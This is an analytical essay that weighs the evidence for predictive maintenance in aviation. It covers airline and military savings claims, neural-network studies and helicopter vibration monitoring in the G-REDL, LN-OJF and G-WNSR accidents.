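*Deep reinforcement learning for predictive aircraft maintenance using probabilistic Remaining-Useful-Life prognostics* (2023), by Lee and Mitici, describes a network that learns by trial and error when to replace an engine. It cut costs by 29.3% compared with replacing engines at the end of their average estimated remaining useful life, and it prevented 95.6% of unscheduled maintenance while wasting only 12.8 flights of engine life. The baseline is weak because, if the estimates are too long as often as they are too short, about half of the engines will fail before they are replaced.

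Many methods, including that of Mitici and colleagues, calculate the cost per flight by dividing the monitored engine's expected cost by its expected life. Koutas and Straub (2025) argue in *Leaf It to Renewal* that the calculation should instead reflect the whole population of engines, because each replacement starts a new life that will probably be closer to the average.

Using an engine's own cost per flight so far instead of the fleet average can change the decision. Suppose engines in a fleet cost 10 to replace and last 200 flights on average, which is 0.05 per flight. For an engine that has made 100 flights, five more flights are worth 0.25. If a failure costs 40 more than a planned replacement, waiting pays only if the chance of failure in those five flights is below about 0.6%. A planner who used the engine's own cost so far, 10 per 100 flights or 0.10 per flight, would value the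 wait at 0.50 and accept a risk of up to 1.25%.

On a simulator and on C-MAPSS, the rules that Koutas and Straub derived did about as well as predictive rules tuned on past failures. They were also less likely to overfit when few failures were available, as is usually the case for an airline. *Branching out* (Koutas and Straub, 2026) extended the approach to parts that share a fixed cost, such as the labour of opening a panel. If opening the panel costs 10 and the two parts behind it cost 10 and 40, replacing both at once costs 60 instead of 70. In a simulated system with two parts, the new rules cost up to 35% less than tuned predictive rules. Both papers compare predictive rules only with each other, so their results don't show how much an airline would save by giving up a fixed schedule.

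The simulations also favour prediction through assumptions that would not hold for many aircraft parts. Every C-MAPSS engine is wearing out, so the planner may replace an engine too early but never removes a healthy one. Replacements are assumed to work perfectly. Neither of the two fleet studies includes the cost of the monitoring system, and both set the cost of a failure at five times that of a planned job. A smaller ratio would reduce the value of preventing failures, and Mitici and colleagues leave the effect of different costs to future work.

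### A claimed saving of 35%

*A Data-Driven Approach to Aircraft Engine MRO Using Enhanced ANNs* (Dagal, Erol and colleagues, 2025) combines a neural network with failure modes, effects and criticality analysis (FMECA), a standard way of ranking possible failures. The network uses engine temperatures, pressures, vibration and oil analyses to predict the probability of failure, the repair time and the cost. FMECA then gives each failure a risk priority number, usually the product of scores for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, so that mechanics can deal with the most critical failures first.

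The paper's abstract reports 94.3% accuracy in predicting failures, 35.3% lower maintenance costs and 40.5% fewer unplanned outages. It says the validation used "real aircraft engine data", but not whether the researchers measured or calculated these reductions. Real sensor data are enough to test a prediction but not to measure a saving, and the abstract mentions no airline, trial period or comparison fleet. Because the network predicts repair costs, the researchers could have calculated a saving without changing how mechanics worked. Without evidence of a trial, the 35.3% and 40.5% should not be treated like reductions that operators report from service.

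The accuracy figure does not show how much the alerts would save, because accuracy can be high simply because failures are rare. An airline would need the precision per removal and its own prices to work out whether the alerts would save money.

The 35.3% saving is hard to interpret because the abstract identifies the alternative only as "conventional methods". According to the abstract, a Weibull analysis confirmed that the components wear out, so replacing them at a well-chosen age would already save money. A 35.3% saving over such a schedule would be impressive, but if the schedule was badly chosen, changing the replacement age might save as much.

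## Have unscheduled removals, delays and costs fallen?

Several airlines and armed forces report large improvements since introducing predictive maintenance, and some are probably real. But nearly all the figures come from organisations that run or sell the systems, and most compare an operator's results with its own earlier ones. Many of the systems also appear to rely on thresholds and engineering rules, so even a well-proven benefit would often be weak evidence for neural networks.

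### Delta's maintenance cancellations

Delta Air Lines has published the most dramatic figures. Delta TechOps, the airline's maintenance division, reports more than 5,600 maintenance cancellations in 2010 and only 55 in 2018, and presents the fall as proof that its predictive maintenance works. Delta did the counting, and the baseline is its own performance eight years earlier. Stern (2019), in *Changing the Aviation Landscape*, a Delta presentation to an airline conference, gives the number for each year:

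| Year | Maintenance cancellations | Changes at Delta |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 5,647 | Passenger survey prompts a drive to avoid cancellations |
| 2011 | 3,134 | |
| 2012 | 1,244 | Delta begins to open more maintenance stations |
| 2013 | 792 | |
| 2014 | 414 | |
| 2015 | 249 | Delta starts aircraft health monitoring and forms a predictive team |
| 2016 | 127 | |
| 2017 | 78 | |
| 2018 | 55 | Delta signs an agreement to use Airbus's Skywise software |

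Most of the fall in Delta's cancellations came before its predictive team existed. Ames (2025), a manager in Delta's predictive engineering group, dates both the team and the aircraft health monitoring programme to 2015. By 2014, annual cancellations had dropped by 5,233, which is 94% of the total reduction up to 2018. They then fell more slowly, by an average of 40% a year from 2014 to 2018 compared with 48% a year from 2010 to 2014, although further cuts were probably harder once so few cancellations remained.

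Delta used some prediction before 2015. Its engine monitoring programme dates from 2002, and Control Global's *Zero Unplanned Downtime Cleared for Takeoff* describes how the airline extended predictive engine software across its fleet after merging with Northwest Airlines. The number of aircraft unexpectedly out of service fell from about 20 a day to about seven. Delta's engineers also invented a vibration monitor so that mechanics could replace instrument cooling fans before they failed.

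But Delta made other changes at the same time. According to Gizmodo's *The Crazy Things Delta Does to Cancel Fewer Flights Than Any Airline*, the 2010 survey showed that passengers would rather wait than have their flight cancelled, so the head of operations control told staff to stop cancelling flights. Delta also spent $2 million to place spare engine starters at every airport that supported its Boeing 767s. With a spare starter, a mechanic can save a flight even if nobody predicted the failure. The airline also moved maintenance managers' desks next to those of the customer departments. Chandler (2015), in *Delta racks up remarkable reliability record*, adds better placement of spare parts and several new maintenance stations.

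Cancellations are also an awkward measure for an airline that prefers delaying flights to cancelling them, because a flight that leaves six hours late does not count as cancelled. Stern gives no matching figures for delays. *Has Delta Lost The "On-Time Machine" Title?*, on the travel blog One Mile at a Time, says Delta "took some liberties" with delays to go 243 days without cancelling a mainline flight in 2018.

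Delta TechOps also reports that more than 95% of its failure predictions are correct, and says it bench-tests removed parts for the predicted fault. This is useful evidence of precision, but not of recall or of cancellations prevented. Neither Delta TechOps nor Stern mentions a neural network. Stern describes an algorithm that tracks key parameters and issues alerts.

### easyJet and Skywise

Skywise is a data platform that Airbus developed with the software company Palantir. One of its best-documented users is easyJet, which flies about 350 Airbus aircraft. In MRO Management's *PAM Dublin 2025* (2025), the airline's head of maintenance operations, Aidan Kearney, credits predictive maintenance with avoiding 1,343 cancellations, 171 major delays and 662 minor ones between January 2019 and September 2025.

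easyJet must have estimated these numbers, since avoided cancellations cannot be observed, but the article does not explain how. An earlier presentation, Sidhu's *Smart Use Of Technology To Reduce Maintenance Cost*, offers a clue. It describes a fuel valve actuator whose readings first crossed an alert threshold on 14 September. Repeated crossings triggered an alert on 22 September, and mechanics replaced the part on 10 October, before the aircraft had displayed any fault. In easyJet's records, 78% of failures of this component put an aircraft out of service for more than three hours.

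An analyst could estimate the disruptions avoided by multiplying the number of replacements by that percentage. If mechanics replaced 100 such actuators after alerts, this would give 78 serious disruptions avoided, assuming all 100 would have failed in service. If routine checks would have caught the problem in 40 of them before they failed, the true number would be about 47. easyJet may have used a more careful method, but an outsider who doesn't know the method cannot tell how far to discount the total.

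The claimed benefit is also too small to show up clearly in the airline's overall record. The three figures add up to 2,176 disruptions, or about 320 a year. If easyJet averaged 500,000 flights a year (an assumed figure that allows for the pandemic), the claimed benefit would be about 0.6 fewer disruptions per 1,000 flights. Dispatch reliability, which the airline puts at 99.57%, would be about 0.06 percentage points lower without the system. A harsh winter or a change in the mix of aircraft could easily produce a difference of that size. Kearney claims only that the airline has maintained its reliability as the fleet has grown.

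Technical delays at easyJet had been falling well before Skywise. When easyJet announced its partnership with Airbus in 2018, it reported that these delays had fallen from 10 per 1,000 flights in 2010 to just over three on its newest aircraft. Because the later figure covers only the newest aircraft, their younger age probably explains some of the improvement.

Sidhu reports 1,964 maintenance interventions from only 13 live models by August 2022. ATW, a trade magazine covering the same talk, reports 35 cancellations and 12 minor delays avoided in a single month. The rate of no fault found was 5% lower for parts removed after alerts than for other removed parts. This gain is surprisingly small, given that easyJet sets its alert thresholds beyond the point at which a part should fail its workshop test. If the readings and the tests measured the same thing, hardly any of these parts would pass.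 Sidhu wants workshops to make their tests reflect how parts behave on the aircraft, which suggests that test results sometimes don't match that behaviour.

Kearney describes algorithms built from design data, manufacturers' tolerances and operator feedback. Neither he nor Sidhu mentions neural networks, and Sidhu's valve example requires only a trend and a threshold.

### Bleed air at Lufthansa Technik

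Lufthansa Technik, the Lufthansa group's maintenance company, sells software that monitors the A320's engine bleed system. In Aviation Week's *Predictive Maintenance's Promise, Part 1*, the company's head of digital solutions reports that customers had 50% fewer aircraft on the ground awaiting repair and 30% lower "engine removal rates". The article gives no baseline, period or fleet size. The 50% appears from context to cover only aircraft grounded by bleed faults, but the article does not make this clear.

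The 30% is harder to interpret because mechanics can usually fix a bleed fault by replacing a valve or sensor, so a large fall in removals of whole engines would be strange. The company may have meant bleed parts mounted on the engine. Aviation Week's *Airlines Using Predictive Maintenance Reap Big Benefits* uses the figure differently, reporting that the same software helps with "up to 30%" of unscheduled removals, without naming the parts. The saving it gives for one bleed valve is modest, at about $4,000 a year in troubleshooting labour and fuel.

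*AVIATAR*, a 2023 conference paper by Lang, who heads the software's sales in the Asia-Pacific region, shows one pressure-regulating valve whose readings declined steadily until they crossed an alert threshold. The readings recovered after mechanics replaced the valve. Lang gives no fleet-wide results and acknowledges that the bleed software is not yet fully developed. The example shows that the software can identify a weak valve, but supporting a 50% reduction would require evidence from many valves, including those that failed without an alert.

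Design changes and scheduled tests could also explain any improvement. In Airbus' *FAST* (2018), an Airbus engineer writes that the company first improved the design of the bleed systems on its older aircraft and then, in 2012, introduced a scheduled Engine Bleed Check on the A320. About every 20 months, mechanics connect a test set to the system and measure temperature control, pressure regulation and pressure control. Each test takes about two working hours and doesn't require removing the valves. If a reading has drifted past a limit, the airline schedules a repair before the fault triggers a warning.

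Airbus reports that the bleed system has become considerably more reliable at airlines that use the scheduled check and is no longer a major concern for them. Airbus gives no numbers either, so its claim is no better supported than Lufthansa Technik's. But if it is true, a customer that adopted both the check and the software would have seen fewer bleed faults even if the software did nothing. A neural network for this system should therefore be compared with the scheduled check, not with waiting for valves to fail.

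### The search for the 35–40%

A widely repeated claim is that predictive maintenance reduces unscheduled maintenance events by 35–40% and raises dispatch reliability from 97.5% to 99.2%. NBAA (2026), the US business aviation association, quotes it from Suresh Narayanan, chief executive of the Dallas maintenance company Jets MRO. He attributes the figures to "data" on aircraft with comprehensive monitoring but names no dataset, fleet or study. *AI-Powered Predictive Maintenance for Aircraft*, a sales page from the software vendor iFactory, gives the same figures but applies them to commercial and cargo fleets.

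No original measurement has been found for the claim. Two older figures are similar, but neither has a known connection to it. In a trial on one system of Cathay Pacific's Airbus A330s, Honeywell (2017) reported 35% fewer operational disruptions, with a false positive rate below 1%. AIN (2019) reported 30% fewer delays and cancellations after Cathay extended the system to 61 aircraft. The other figure is from a separate Honeywell (2017) presentation, which cites an International Air Transport Association (IATA) estimate that predictive maintenance can increase aircraft availability by up to 35%. Availability is the share of time an aircraft is fit to fly, so that estimate does not mean 35% fewer failures.

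The parts of the claim also describe effects of very different sizes. A rise in dispatch reliability from 97.5% to 99.2% means that technical disruptions fall from 2.5% of departures to 0.8%, a reduction of 68%. That could happen alongside a 35–40% fall in unscheduled work if the system mainly prevented the most disruptive faults, but that would need evidence. The starting point of 97.5% is also low for an airline. IATA's *Maintenance Cost data eXchange (MCX)* (2026) gives an average of 98.86% for 28 airlines with 2,703 aircraft. An airline starting at that average could not gain 1.7 percentage points, because its reliability would have to exceed 100%.

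Vendors' figures can mislead even when they are accurate. Boeing advertises customer results of $1.2 million in monthly savings and a 64% reduction in average delay time. A shorter average delay does not mean fewer delays. If an airline has ten delays of 20 minutes and ten of 100 minutes, the average is 60 minutes, and a system that prevented all the short ones would raise it to 100.

### What the US forces report

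The US military figures have the advantage that an outside body, the Government Accountability Office, collected them and examined how the services had arrived at them. But the services made the estimates themselves. In its 2022 report, GAO lists the following for aircraft:

| Aircraft | Reported benefit | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Army UH-60 helicopters | $215 million in costs avoided; 5,324 maintenance hours moved to other work | Six years |
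| Navy and Marine Corps H-1 helicopters | $100 million avoided by adjusting maintenance intervals | Five fiscal years |
| Navy F/A-18 and related jets (about 400) | $110 million avoided | Since 2019 |
| Air Force C-5 transports (eight) | $1.2 million avoided; 84 hours of unscheduled maintenance eliminated | Under two years |
| Air Force B-1 bombers (ten) | $5 million saved | Two years |

The figures are hard to check because GAO does not break them down. On the C-5, $1.2 million for 84 hours comes to about $14,000 an hour. Labour alone cannot cost that much, so most of the sum must represent something else, such as parts, transport or the value of having an aircraft available. The UH-60 figures give about $40,000 an hour. GAO reports that the Army reduced parts costs for the UH-60 by 16%, which probably accounts for some of that amount. It does not explain how the Army separated the effect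 of prediction from changes in flying hours or prices.

"Cost avoidance" is an estimate of what a service would have spent without the programme. It may not reduce the budget; the maintenance hours that the Army saved, for example, went to other work. Suppose that mechanics act on 100 alerts, at the invented valve prices used in the cost calculation. If every valve would have failed, the airline or service avoids $70,000 per valve, or $7 million. If only 60 would have failed, it avoids $4.2 million but spends $800,000 on needless removals, for a net benefit of $3.4 million. The claimed saving can therefore roughly double depending on how many valves the analyst assumes would have failed if left in place.

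GAO's main criticism was that the military services generally lacked measures of whether predictive maintenance worked. Maintenance staff combined existing statistics with their own judgement to attribute improvements to it. Army officials said they were confident of the benefits, but they had no specific metric and too little historical data to show cause and effect. The Navy had gone furthest, with a goal of reducing unplanned work to 20% of maintenance on the F/A-18. But a squadron can reduce the unplanned share by doing more planned work, without preventing any failures.

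According to DefenseScoop's *Watchdog*, a Pentagon inspector general's audit published the same year found that none of the services had fully implemented predictive maintenance on any weapon system. The inspector general recommended a standard way to identify parts that mechanics had removed because of a prediction. Without one, analysts cannot reliably separate those parts from ordinary removals or compare what the workshop found in each group.

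The military savings are also weak evidence about neural networks. The H-1 savings came from changing maintenance intervals. The UH-60 already carried software that identified parts needing replacement, but the machine-learning algorithms the Army was developing for it were still at an early stage in 2022. Simpler monitoring therefore probably produced most of the $215 million.

GAO made 16 recommendations and still listed seven as open in January 2026. Its recommendations to set measurable goals and monitor results remained open for the Army, the Air Force and the Marine Corps, but GAO had closed both for the Navy. The Navy now tracks scheduled and unscheduled maintenance hours per flight hour, among other measures, and in April 2025 it issued guidance for reporting them every year. The Army expected to develop its metrics in 2027. The Air Force had planned to finish its own by December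 2025 but had sent GAO no update.

### PANDA

The clearest use of neural networks in these programmes is the US Air Force's Predictive Analytics and Decision Assistant (PANDA), the service's official system for predictive maintenance. The Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *PANDA* describes two methods, one that forecasts failures from a component's maintenance history and one that looks for signs of deterioration in sensor data. The Air Force's *Rapid Sustainment Office’s CBM+ artificial intelligence toolkit* reports that maintainers of 16 aircraft types use the system and that it routinely produces more than 30,000 recommendations and alerts.

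The software company C3 AI helped build PANDA and started the sensor models with the B-1B bomber. C3 AI's *Enterprise AI for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (2023) describes 29 models that cover 11 failure modes. The company took recordings from 5,000 flights, removed the stretches in which a system might already have been deteriorating, and trained models to predict each sensor's healthy reading from the sensors around it. These are normal-behaviour models, like the one for Rolls-Royce engines, and the methods used include autoencoders and transformers. Some models detect a symptom, such as overheating, and others try to identify the faulty component, such as a valve.

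C3 AI's main performance figure is "92% accuracy of alerts scored", which it does not define. It probably means that reviewers judged 92% of the alerts they assessed to be correct. If so, the figure depends on how many alerts they assessed and how they chose them. For example, if PANDA issued 1,000 alerts and engineers scored 200, of which 184 were correct, the accuracy of the scored alerts would be 92%, but the share of all 1,000 that were correct could be anywhere between 18% and 98%. C3 AI also reports hundreds of detected failures but not the number missed, so readers cannot calculate recall.

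Air Force officials have made stronger claims about outcomes. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force selects AI-enabled predictive maintenance program as system of record*, Lieutenant Colonel Michael Lasher credits the toolset with "a complete elimination of unscheduled breaks" in some B-1 systems and 51% fewer hours of unscheduled maintenance on them. Both claims can be true if a "break" means only a fault that grounds the aircraft and smaller repairs make up the remaining hours. The article doesn't give the number of aircraft, the period or the earlier failure rate, so the lack of breaks could be due to chance. For example, a system that averages two independent failures a year has a 14% chance of having none in a given year, even if its reliability hasn't changed.

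It is also unclear which software produced the savings. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base describes B-1 staff acting on predictive alerts from an earlier toolkit, before C3 AI's sensor models existed. C3 AI deployed the first of those models in December 2022, the same month GAO published its report. The $5 million saving on ten B-1s therefore came before these neural networks and cannot be evidence for them.

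By August 2026, most of the Air Force's efforts to use AI in maintenance were still in experimentation or market research, according to officials quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force explores AI tools to predict aircraft failures, strengthen sustainment*. Some programmes already used predictive tools, including one for the engines of the T-38 trainer and the C-130 transport, and officials expected to introduce AI-enabled maintenance on the B-52 within a year. Colonel Timothy Spaulding, who oversees the bomber programmes, said turning old maintenance data into reliable forecasts was "very difficult to do in practice".

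### Why a fall may have other causes

Before-and-after comparisons are especially unreliable for this decade because the pandemic disrupted maintenance everywhere. The consultancy BCG reports that maintenance cancellations per 1,000 departures have doubled or tripled since the pandemic began, with only partial recovery. An airline that bought a predictive system in 2019 could therefore have more cancellations today even if the system works well, while one that bought it at the worst point could show an improvement that the system didn't cause. Industry averages can't show whether these systems work either, since Lufthansa Technik estimated in 2021 that only about 50 airlines were acting on predictions for parts other than engines.

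Regression to the mean can also make monitoring look more effective than it is. Operators naturally start with the parts that have caused the most trouble, and Air Force officials told GAO that they select components partly in this way. Some of those parts will have had an unlucky year. As an extreme case, suppose an airline has 100 types of component, each averaging 20 unscheduled removals a year. By chance alone, the worst five in a year will have about 29 each. If the airline then monitors those five, it should expect about 20 removals of each the following year, a fall of roughly 30%, even if the monitoring has no effect.

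Real components differ in their true failure rates, so the effect is usually smaller than this. Averaging over several earlier years would also reduce it. Delta's figures fell for eight years in a row, which chance alone could not explain. But Delta started from an unusually poor year, 2010, two years after a difficult merger, so some recovery was likely under almost any competent plan.

If bleed faults cause 6% of an airline's technical groundings, halving those faults reduces the total by only 3%. A company that sells 20 predictors can also advertise the one with the best result. That result will tend to overstate how well the predictor works because it is partly due to chance, which is also why the worst components tend to improve.

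Design changes are harder to allow for because they often target the same parts as the alerts, as happened with the 737 MAX valve. To separate the two effects, an analyst would need to know which version of the part each aircraft had on each flight. Few of the published figures come with any sign that someone checked this.

### A rollout that would settle it

An airline could avoid most of these problems by introducing the alerts on different aircraft at different times, in random order. For example, an airline with 200 aircraft of one type could install the software on all of them but keep the alerts hidden at first. It could then randomly divide the fleet into eight groups of 25 and show maintenance control the alerts for one more group every three months. Required inspections would continue on every aircraft, so those still waiting for alerts would be no worse off than before.

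At any time during the rollout, the airline can compare aircraft with and without visible alerts in the same season, with the same spare parts supply and staff. Suppose technical disruptions per 1,000 flights fall from 10 to 7 in the first groups and from 10 to 8 in the groups still waiting. In a before-and-after comparison, the alerts would appear to reduce disruptions by 30%. The better estimate is $1-(7/10)/(8/10)$, or 12.5%, because disruptions fell by a fifth even without the alerts.

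With many groups and periods, analysts can fit all the data at once:

$$\log E[Y_{gt}] = \log n_{gt} + a_g + b_t + \theta x_{gt}.$$

Here $Y_{gt}$ is the number of disruptions in group $g$ during period $t$, and $n_{gt}$ is the number of flights. The term $a_g$ accounts for lasting differences between groups, and $b_t$ accounts for anything that affects the whole fleet in a given period. The variable $x_{gt}$ is 1 if the group's alerts are visible and 0 if they are hidden. The disruption rate with visible alerts divided by the rate with hidden alerts is $e^{\theta}$, which is 0.875 in the example above.

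The airline would need to count all removals, not only unscheduled ones, so that it could not improve the result by relabelling work as planned. It would also need to record delays, cancellations, removed parts in which no fault was found, and total spending, including on the software. Analysts would have to track parts by serial number. The trial would underestimate the benefit if the alerts taught mechanics to spot the same fault on aircraft whose alerts were still hidden.

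A large airline could run a trial of this kind. Suppose it has 200 aircraft, each making 1,500 flights a year, and bleed faults disrupt one flight in 2,000. If half the aircraft had alerts for two years and the alerts reduced disruptions by 30%, the airline would expect about 105 disruptions in that half and about 150 in the other. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. A staggered rollout would need somewhat more data, because the fleet would be evenly divided for only part of the trial. An airline with 20 aircraft would need to pool its data with other airlines.

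To find out whether a neural network is worth having, the airline would also need a group that received alerts from a simple threshold rule. Without that group, a good result would show that warnings help, but the rule might have produced most of the same warnings.

None of the airlines, vendors or military services discussed here describes a rollout of this kind in the accounts cited, though one may have run such a trial without publishing it or published it elsewhere. easyJet may already have some of the necessary data. It began fitting its aircraft with new data-transmission equipment in 2018, paused during the pandemic and finished in 2022, so for several years some of its aircraft could send far more data than others. The airline did not describe the order of installation as random, and the pandemic fell in the middle of the rollout. Even so, comparing equipped and unequipped aircraft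 of similar age month by month would give much stronger evidence than counting avoided cancellations.

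## Has it prevented accidents?

The most direct evidence comes from helicopters, because some of their parts have no backup. If the main gearbox, which carries the engines' power to the rotor, breaks apart in flight, the rotor can come off and everyone on board is likely to die. On an airliner, redundancy keeps most component failures from becoming dangerous, so a warning system has few accidents to prevent.

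### From vibration to a warning

A health and usage monitoring system (HUMS) records a helicopter's vibration and usage. Sensors on the gearbox casing measure the vibration, and a computer condenses it into numbers called condition indicators, such as the vibration's strength at the frequency at which a gear's teeth meet. For gears, the computer first averages the recording over many turns of the shaft. This preserves the gear's own vibration, which repeats every turn, and largely cancels unrelated noise. Averaging 100 turns reduces random noise to a tenth. After the flight, engineers download the indicators to a ground station, which compares them with thresholds. Some systems also log signals from chip detectors, which are magnetic plugs that collect metal particles from the oil.

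Operators fitted the first of these systems to North Sea helicopters in the early 1990s. In the foreword to its *Intelligent Management of Helicopter Vibration Health Monitoring Data* (2012), the UK Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) says it believes that they contributed significantly to a fall in accidents caused by the state of the aircraft, but it gives no accident rates from before and after. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) had already looked at individual cases and thought that condition monitoring could have prevented some of those accidents, according to *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma* (Jarvis and Sleight, 2011).

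The belief is plausible, but a regional fleet has too few accidents to confirm it easily. Suppose there were six airworthiness accidents in the decade before HUMS and two in the decade after, with the same amount of flying (invented numbers). If the risk of an accident had not changed, chance alone would produce a split at least that favourable about 14% of the time. Operators also replace helicopters, redesign parts and change their maintenance over twenty years, so even a clear fall in accidents would have several possible causes.

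### Learned anomaly detection on the North Sea

In 2002, a chip warning led mechanics to remove the main gearbox of a Super Puma, a large helicopter used to carry oil workers. One of its gears, a bevel pinion that helps turn the drive towards the rotor, had a large crack. Such a crack would normally shed no metal, but a secondary crack happened to release a fragment. Some of the pinion's vibration indicators had been drifting, but none had triggered a HUMS alert.

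The incident helped persuade the CAA to commission a better method. GE Aviation developed one between 2004 and 2009 with Bristow Helicopters, using data from Bristow's European fleet of AS332L Super Pumas, which numbered 15 at the start. The method learns what healthy vibration looks like, but it is a Gaussian mixture model and not a neural network. It describes the normal readings $x$ as a weighted sum of bell curves,

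$$p(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\,\mathcal N(x;\mu_k,\Sigma_k),$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of curve $k$, $\mu_k$ its centre and $\Sigma_k$ its spread in each direction. A low value of $p(x)$ means that the readings are unusual. Several curves are necessary because healthy gearboxes differ. If half of them gave a reading near 2 and the other half near 6, a single bell curve would treat 4 as the most normal reading of all, although no healthy gearbox produced it.

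GE built four models for most gears and shafts. Two combined eight indicators, and two used a separate pair of indicators. One model of each kind used the readings themselves, and the other used how far the readings had moved from their earlier median. An alert required three of the last four scores to cross a threshold. The training data contained undetected faults, mostly in sensors and wiring, so the software removed the parts of each model that seemed to describe abnormal readings. GE would normally set the share removed at 1% or 2%, but Bristow's data were poor enough to need 8%.

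When GE ran the method on the old data from the cracked pinion, the scores became clearly abnormal about 40 flying hours before mechanics removed the gearbox. This shows that the existing indicators contained a warning that separate thresholds had missed. But this is one case, and the engineers knew about the crack before they designed the method, so the result cannot show how many other cracks the method would catch.

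Bristow then used the system alongside its existing HUMS in two trials:

| | June to November 2006 | January to December 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| Flying hours | 9,951 | 11,096 |
| Alerts from the existing HUMS | 1,381 | 1,749 |
| Alerts from the mixture models | 1,484 | 1,509 |
| Existing HUMS, alerts per 100 hours | 13.9 | 15.8 |
| Mixture models, alerts per 100 hours | 14.9 | 13.6 |
| Mixture models with a stricter threshold, alerts per 100 hours | Not calculated | 5.3 |

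The 2008 figures for the existing system are raw counts, without a new filter that operators could apply. The mixture models monitored 35 gears and shafts separately, while the existing system monitored 32, so the totals are not perfectly comparable. The stricter threshold would have cut the models' alerts in 2008 from 1,509 to 587 and still caught 14 of the 15 cases that GE chose as examples from that trial and the months before it.

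Those examples are more informative than the totals. In the first trial, GE listed six faults that the models found and the existing HUMS did not. Five were in the monitoring equipment itself, and one was a possible gearbox fault. The models missed damaged tail rotor bearings that the existing system had caught, but GE later added shaft models, which detected the damage in the old data. In the second trial, the models had been alerting on an accessory gearbox for about a year, while the existing system gave no alert. Bristow rejected the gearbox, and the readings returned to normal after the replacement.

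Nobody can say how close that gearbox was to failing. Bristow asked the manufacturer for a report on its condition but had not received one by the end of the trial. The same happened with every part that Bristow rejected for abnormal vibration or metal in the oil during the two trials. GE therefore judged the alerts by whether Bristow thought maintenance was necessary and whether the readings then returned to normal. By that standard, the models often gave earlier and clearer warnings than the thresholds, but the trials did not establish that any alert prevented an accident.

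In December 2011, the CAA nevertheless wrote that this method or an equivalent would raise gearbox monitoring to a satisfactory level. It also funded a follow-up, *The Application of Advanced Anomaly Detection to Tail Rotor HUMS Data* (2012), which included data from three aircraft that had suffered accidents or incidents. By then, GE had tried the gearbox method on data from a fatal accident and found nothing.

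### G-REDL: no sign in the vibration, but metal in the oil

On 1 April 2009, the main gearbox of a Super Puma helicopter registered G-REDL broke apart over the North Sea. The rotor separated, and all 16 people on board died. A fatigue crack had split one of eight planet gears, which circle a central gear in the last stage before the rotor. Each planet gear turns on a bearing, and its inner surface is the bearing's outer track.

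The vibration indicators showed no unusual trend for that part of the gearbox. At the investigators' request, GE applied its new method to G-REDL's data and found no anomaly related to the failed gear. Jarvis and Sleight explain why this was likely. A damaged bearing produces weak, high-frequency vibration that fades quickly with distance, and according to the HUMS maker's training notes, a sensor more than one bearing diameter away was less likely to get a useful signal. Planet gears are especially hard to monitor because they move around inside the casing while the sensors stay still. Bearing vibration also does not repeat with each turn of the shaft, so averaging cannot remove the noise.

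These limits come from the measurements, so they would also have applied to a neural network given the same indicators. A network using the raw vibration data might detect more, although there may have been little to detect. The cockpit voice recorder picked up frequencies consistent with a defect in the ring gear around the planet gears, but only about three and a half minutes before the crew's first warning.

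The oil system gave a much earlier sign. The AAIB's *Report on the accident to Aerospatiale (Eurocopter) AS332 L2 Super Puma, G-REDL* (2011) lists 667 chip warnings that HUMS recorded on 24 March, eight days before the accident. Nobody investigated them because the ground station's summary screens left out alerts when the data card had not been closed correctly. The next day, 36 flying hours before the accident, mechanics found a metal particle on the chip detector. They misidentified it as plating, but it had come from the gear that later failed.

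The engineers asked the manufacturer for help. They thought the problem was complicated because HUMS was also showing a possible trend on a different gear. Over calls and emails, the manufacturer's staff came to believe that the particles were from another part of the gearbox and that the mechanics had already completed the prescribed checks. Nobody opened the module that contained the cracked gear. A magnet in the oil gave a warning of this failure that vibration monitoring did not, but the people involved misunderstood it.

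### LN-OJF: no warning at all

After the accident, European regulators ordered more frequent checks of the chip detectors and the removal of a ring of magnets that had been trapping particles before they reached some of the detectors. Seven years later, on 29 April 2016, the same kind of gear failed in a newer Super Puma, LN-OJF, near the Norwegian coast. The rotor came off, and all 13 people on board died.

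The Accident Investigation Board Norway's *Report on the Air Accident Near Turøy, Øygarden Municipality, Hordaland County, Norway* (2018) concludes that the helicopter's maintenance procedures and monitoring systems were unlikely to detect the failure. The crack started at a tiny pit in the bearing track and grew beneath the surface, so it shed little metal, and this time no particle was overlooked. According to the FAA's *Airbus Helicopters EC 225 LP Super Puma*, the cracks developed in no more than 260 flight hours, and the vibration data showed no abnormal trend in any monitored part.

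Tests after the G-REDL accident showed that the chip detectors caught only about 12% of the debris from this part of the gearbox. If each particle has an independent 12% chance of detection, the chance of catching at least one of $n$ particles is $1-0.88^n$, which is 92% for 20 particles but 47% for five. The detectors could therefore work reasonably well for a badly flaking bearing and still miss a crack that released a few fragments.

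The Norwegian investigators recommended research into better monitoring, but they also wanted the manufacturer to redesign the gearbox so that its safety did not depend only on detection systems or maintenance checks. In the original safety case, the manufacturer had calculated the probability of a catastrophic failure of these gears on the earlier Super Puma at less than one in a billion per flight hour, but had not considered this way of failing. A model trained on known faults could easily have the same gap.

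### G-WNSR: a warning that nobody saw in time

In the third accident, HUMS detected the fault. On 27 December 2016, a Sikorsky S-92 recorded a series of vibration readings above their limits for a bearing in the tail rotor controls. According to *Sikorsky S-92A, G-WNSR*, the AAIB's account of the accident, an engineer downloaded the data that night and noticed something unusual in the tail gearbox, but missed the readings above the limits, partly because of how the software displayed them. The software also had an undocumented display fault, and staff did not always use the viewing method that the manufacturer recommended. The helicopter went back into service.

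The next morning's first flight produced more exceedances, which nobody was due to see until the helicopter returned to Aberdeen. On the next lift-off, it swung 45° to the right without any command. The pilots put it down, tried again, found the controls normal and blamed the wind. Five minutes later, as they landed on a gas platform, they lost all control of the tail rotor. The helicopter hit the deck heavily and turned through about 180° before stopping near the edge, but nobody was hurt.

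A more accurate model would have made little difference here unless its results were also presented more clearly, but delivering the data faster might have made a large difference. If the crew had seen the exceedances after the first landing that day, they would have had a reason to stay on the ground. In 2018, the AAIB asked European regulators to require that crews receive such information at least before take-off and after landing. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) left this optional in its revised guidance of December 2024, arguing that a requirement was unjustified and could be counterproductive, since a false alert in flight might push a crew into a dangerous emergency landing. The AAIB replied that it had deliberately left out alerts in flight, and rated the response "Not Adequate".

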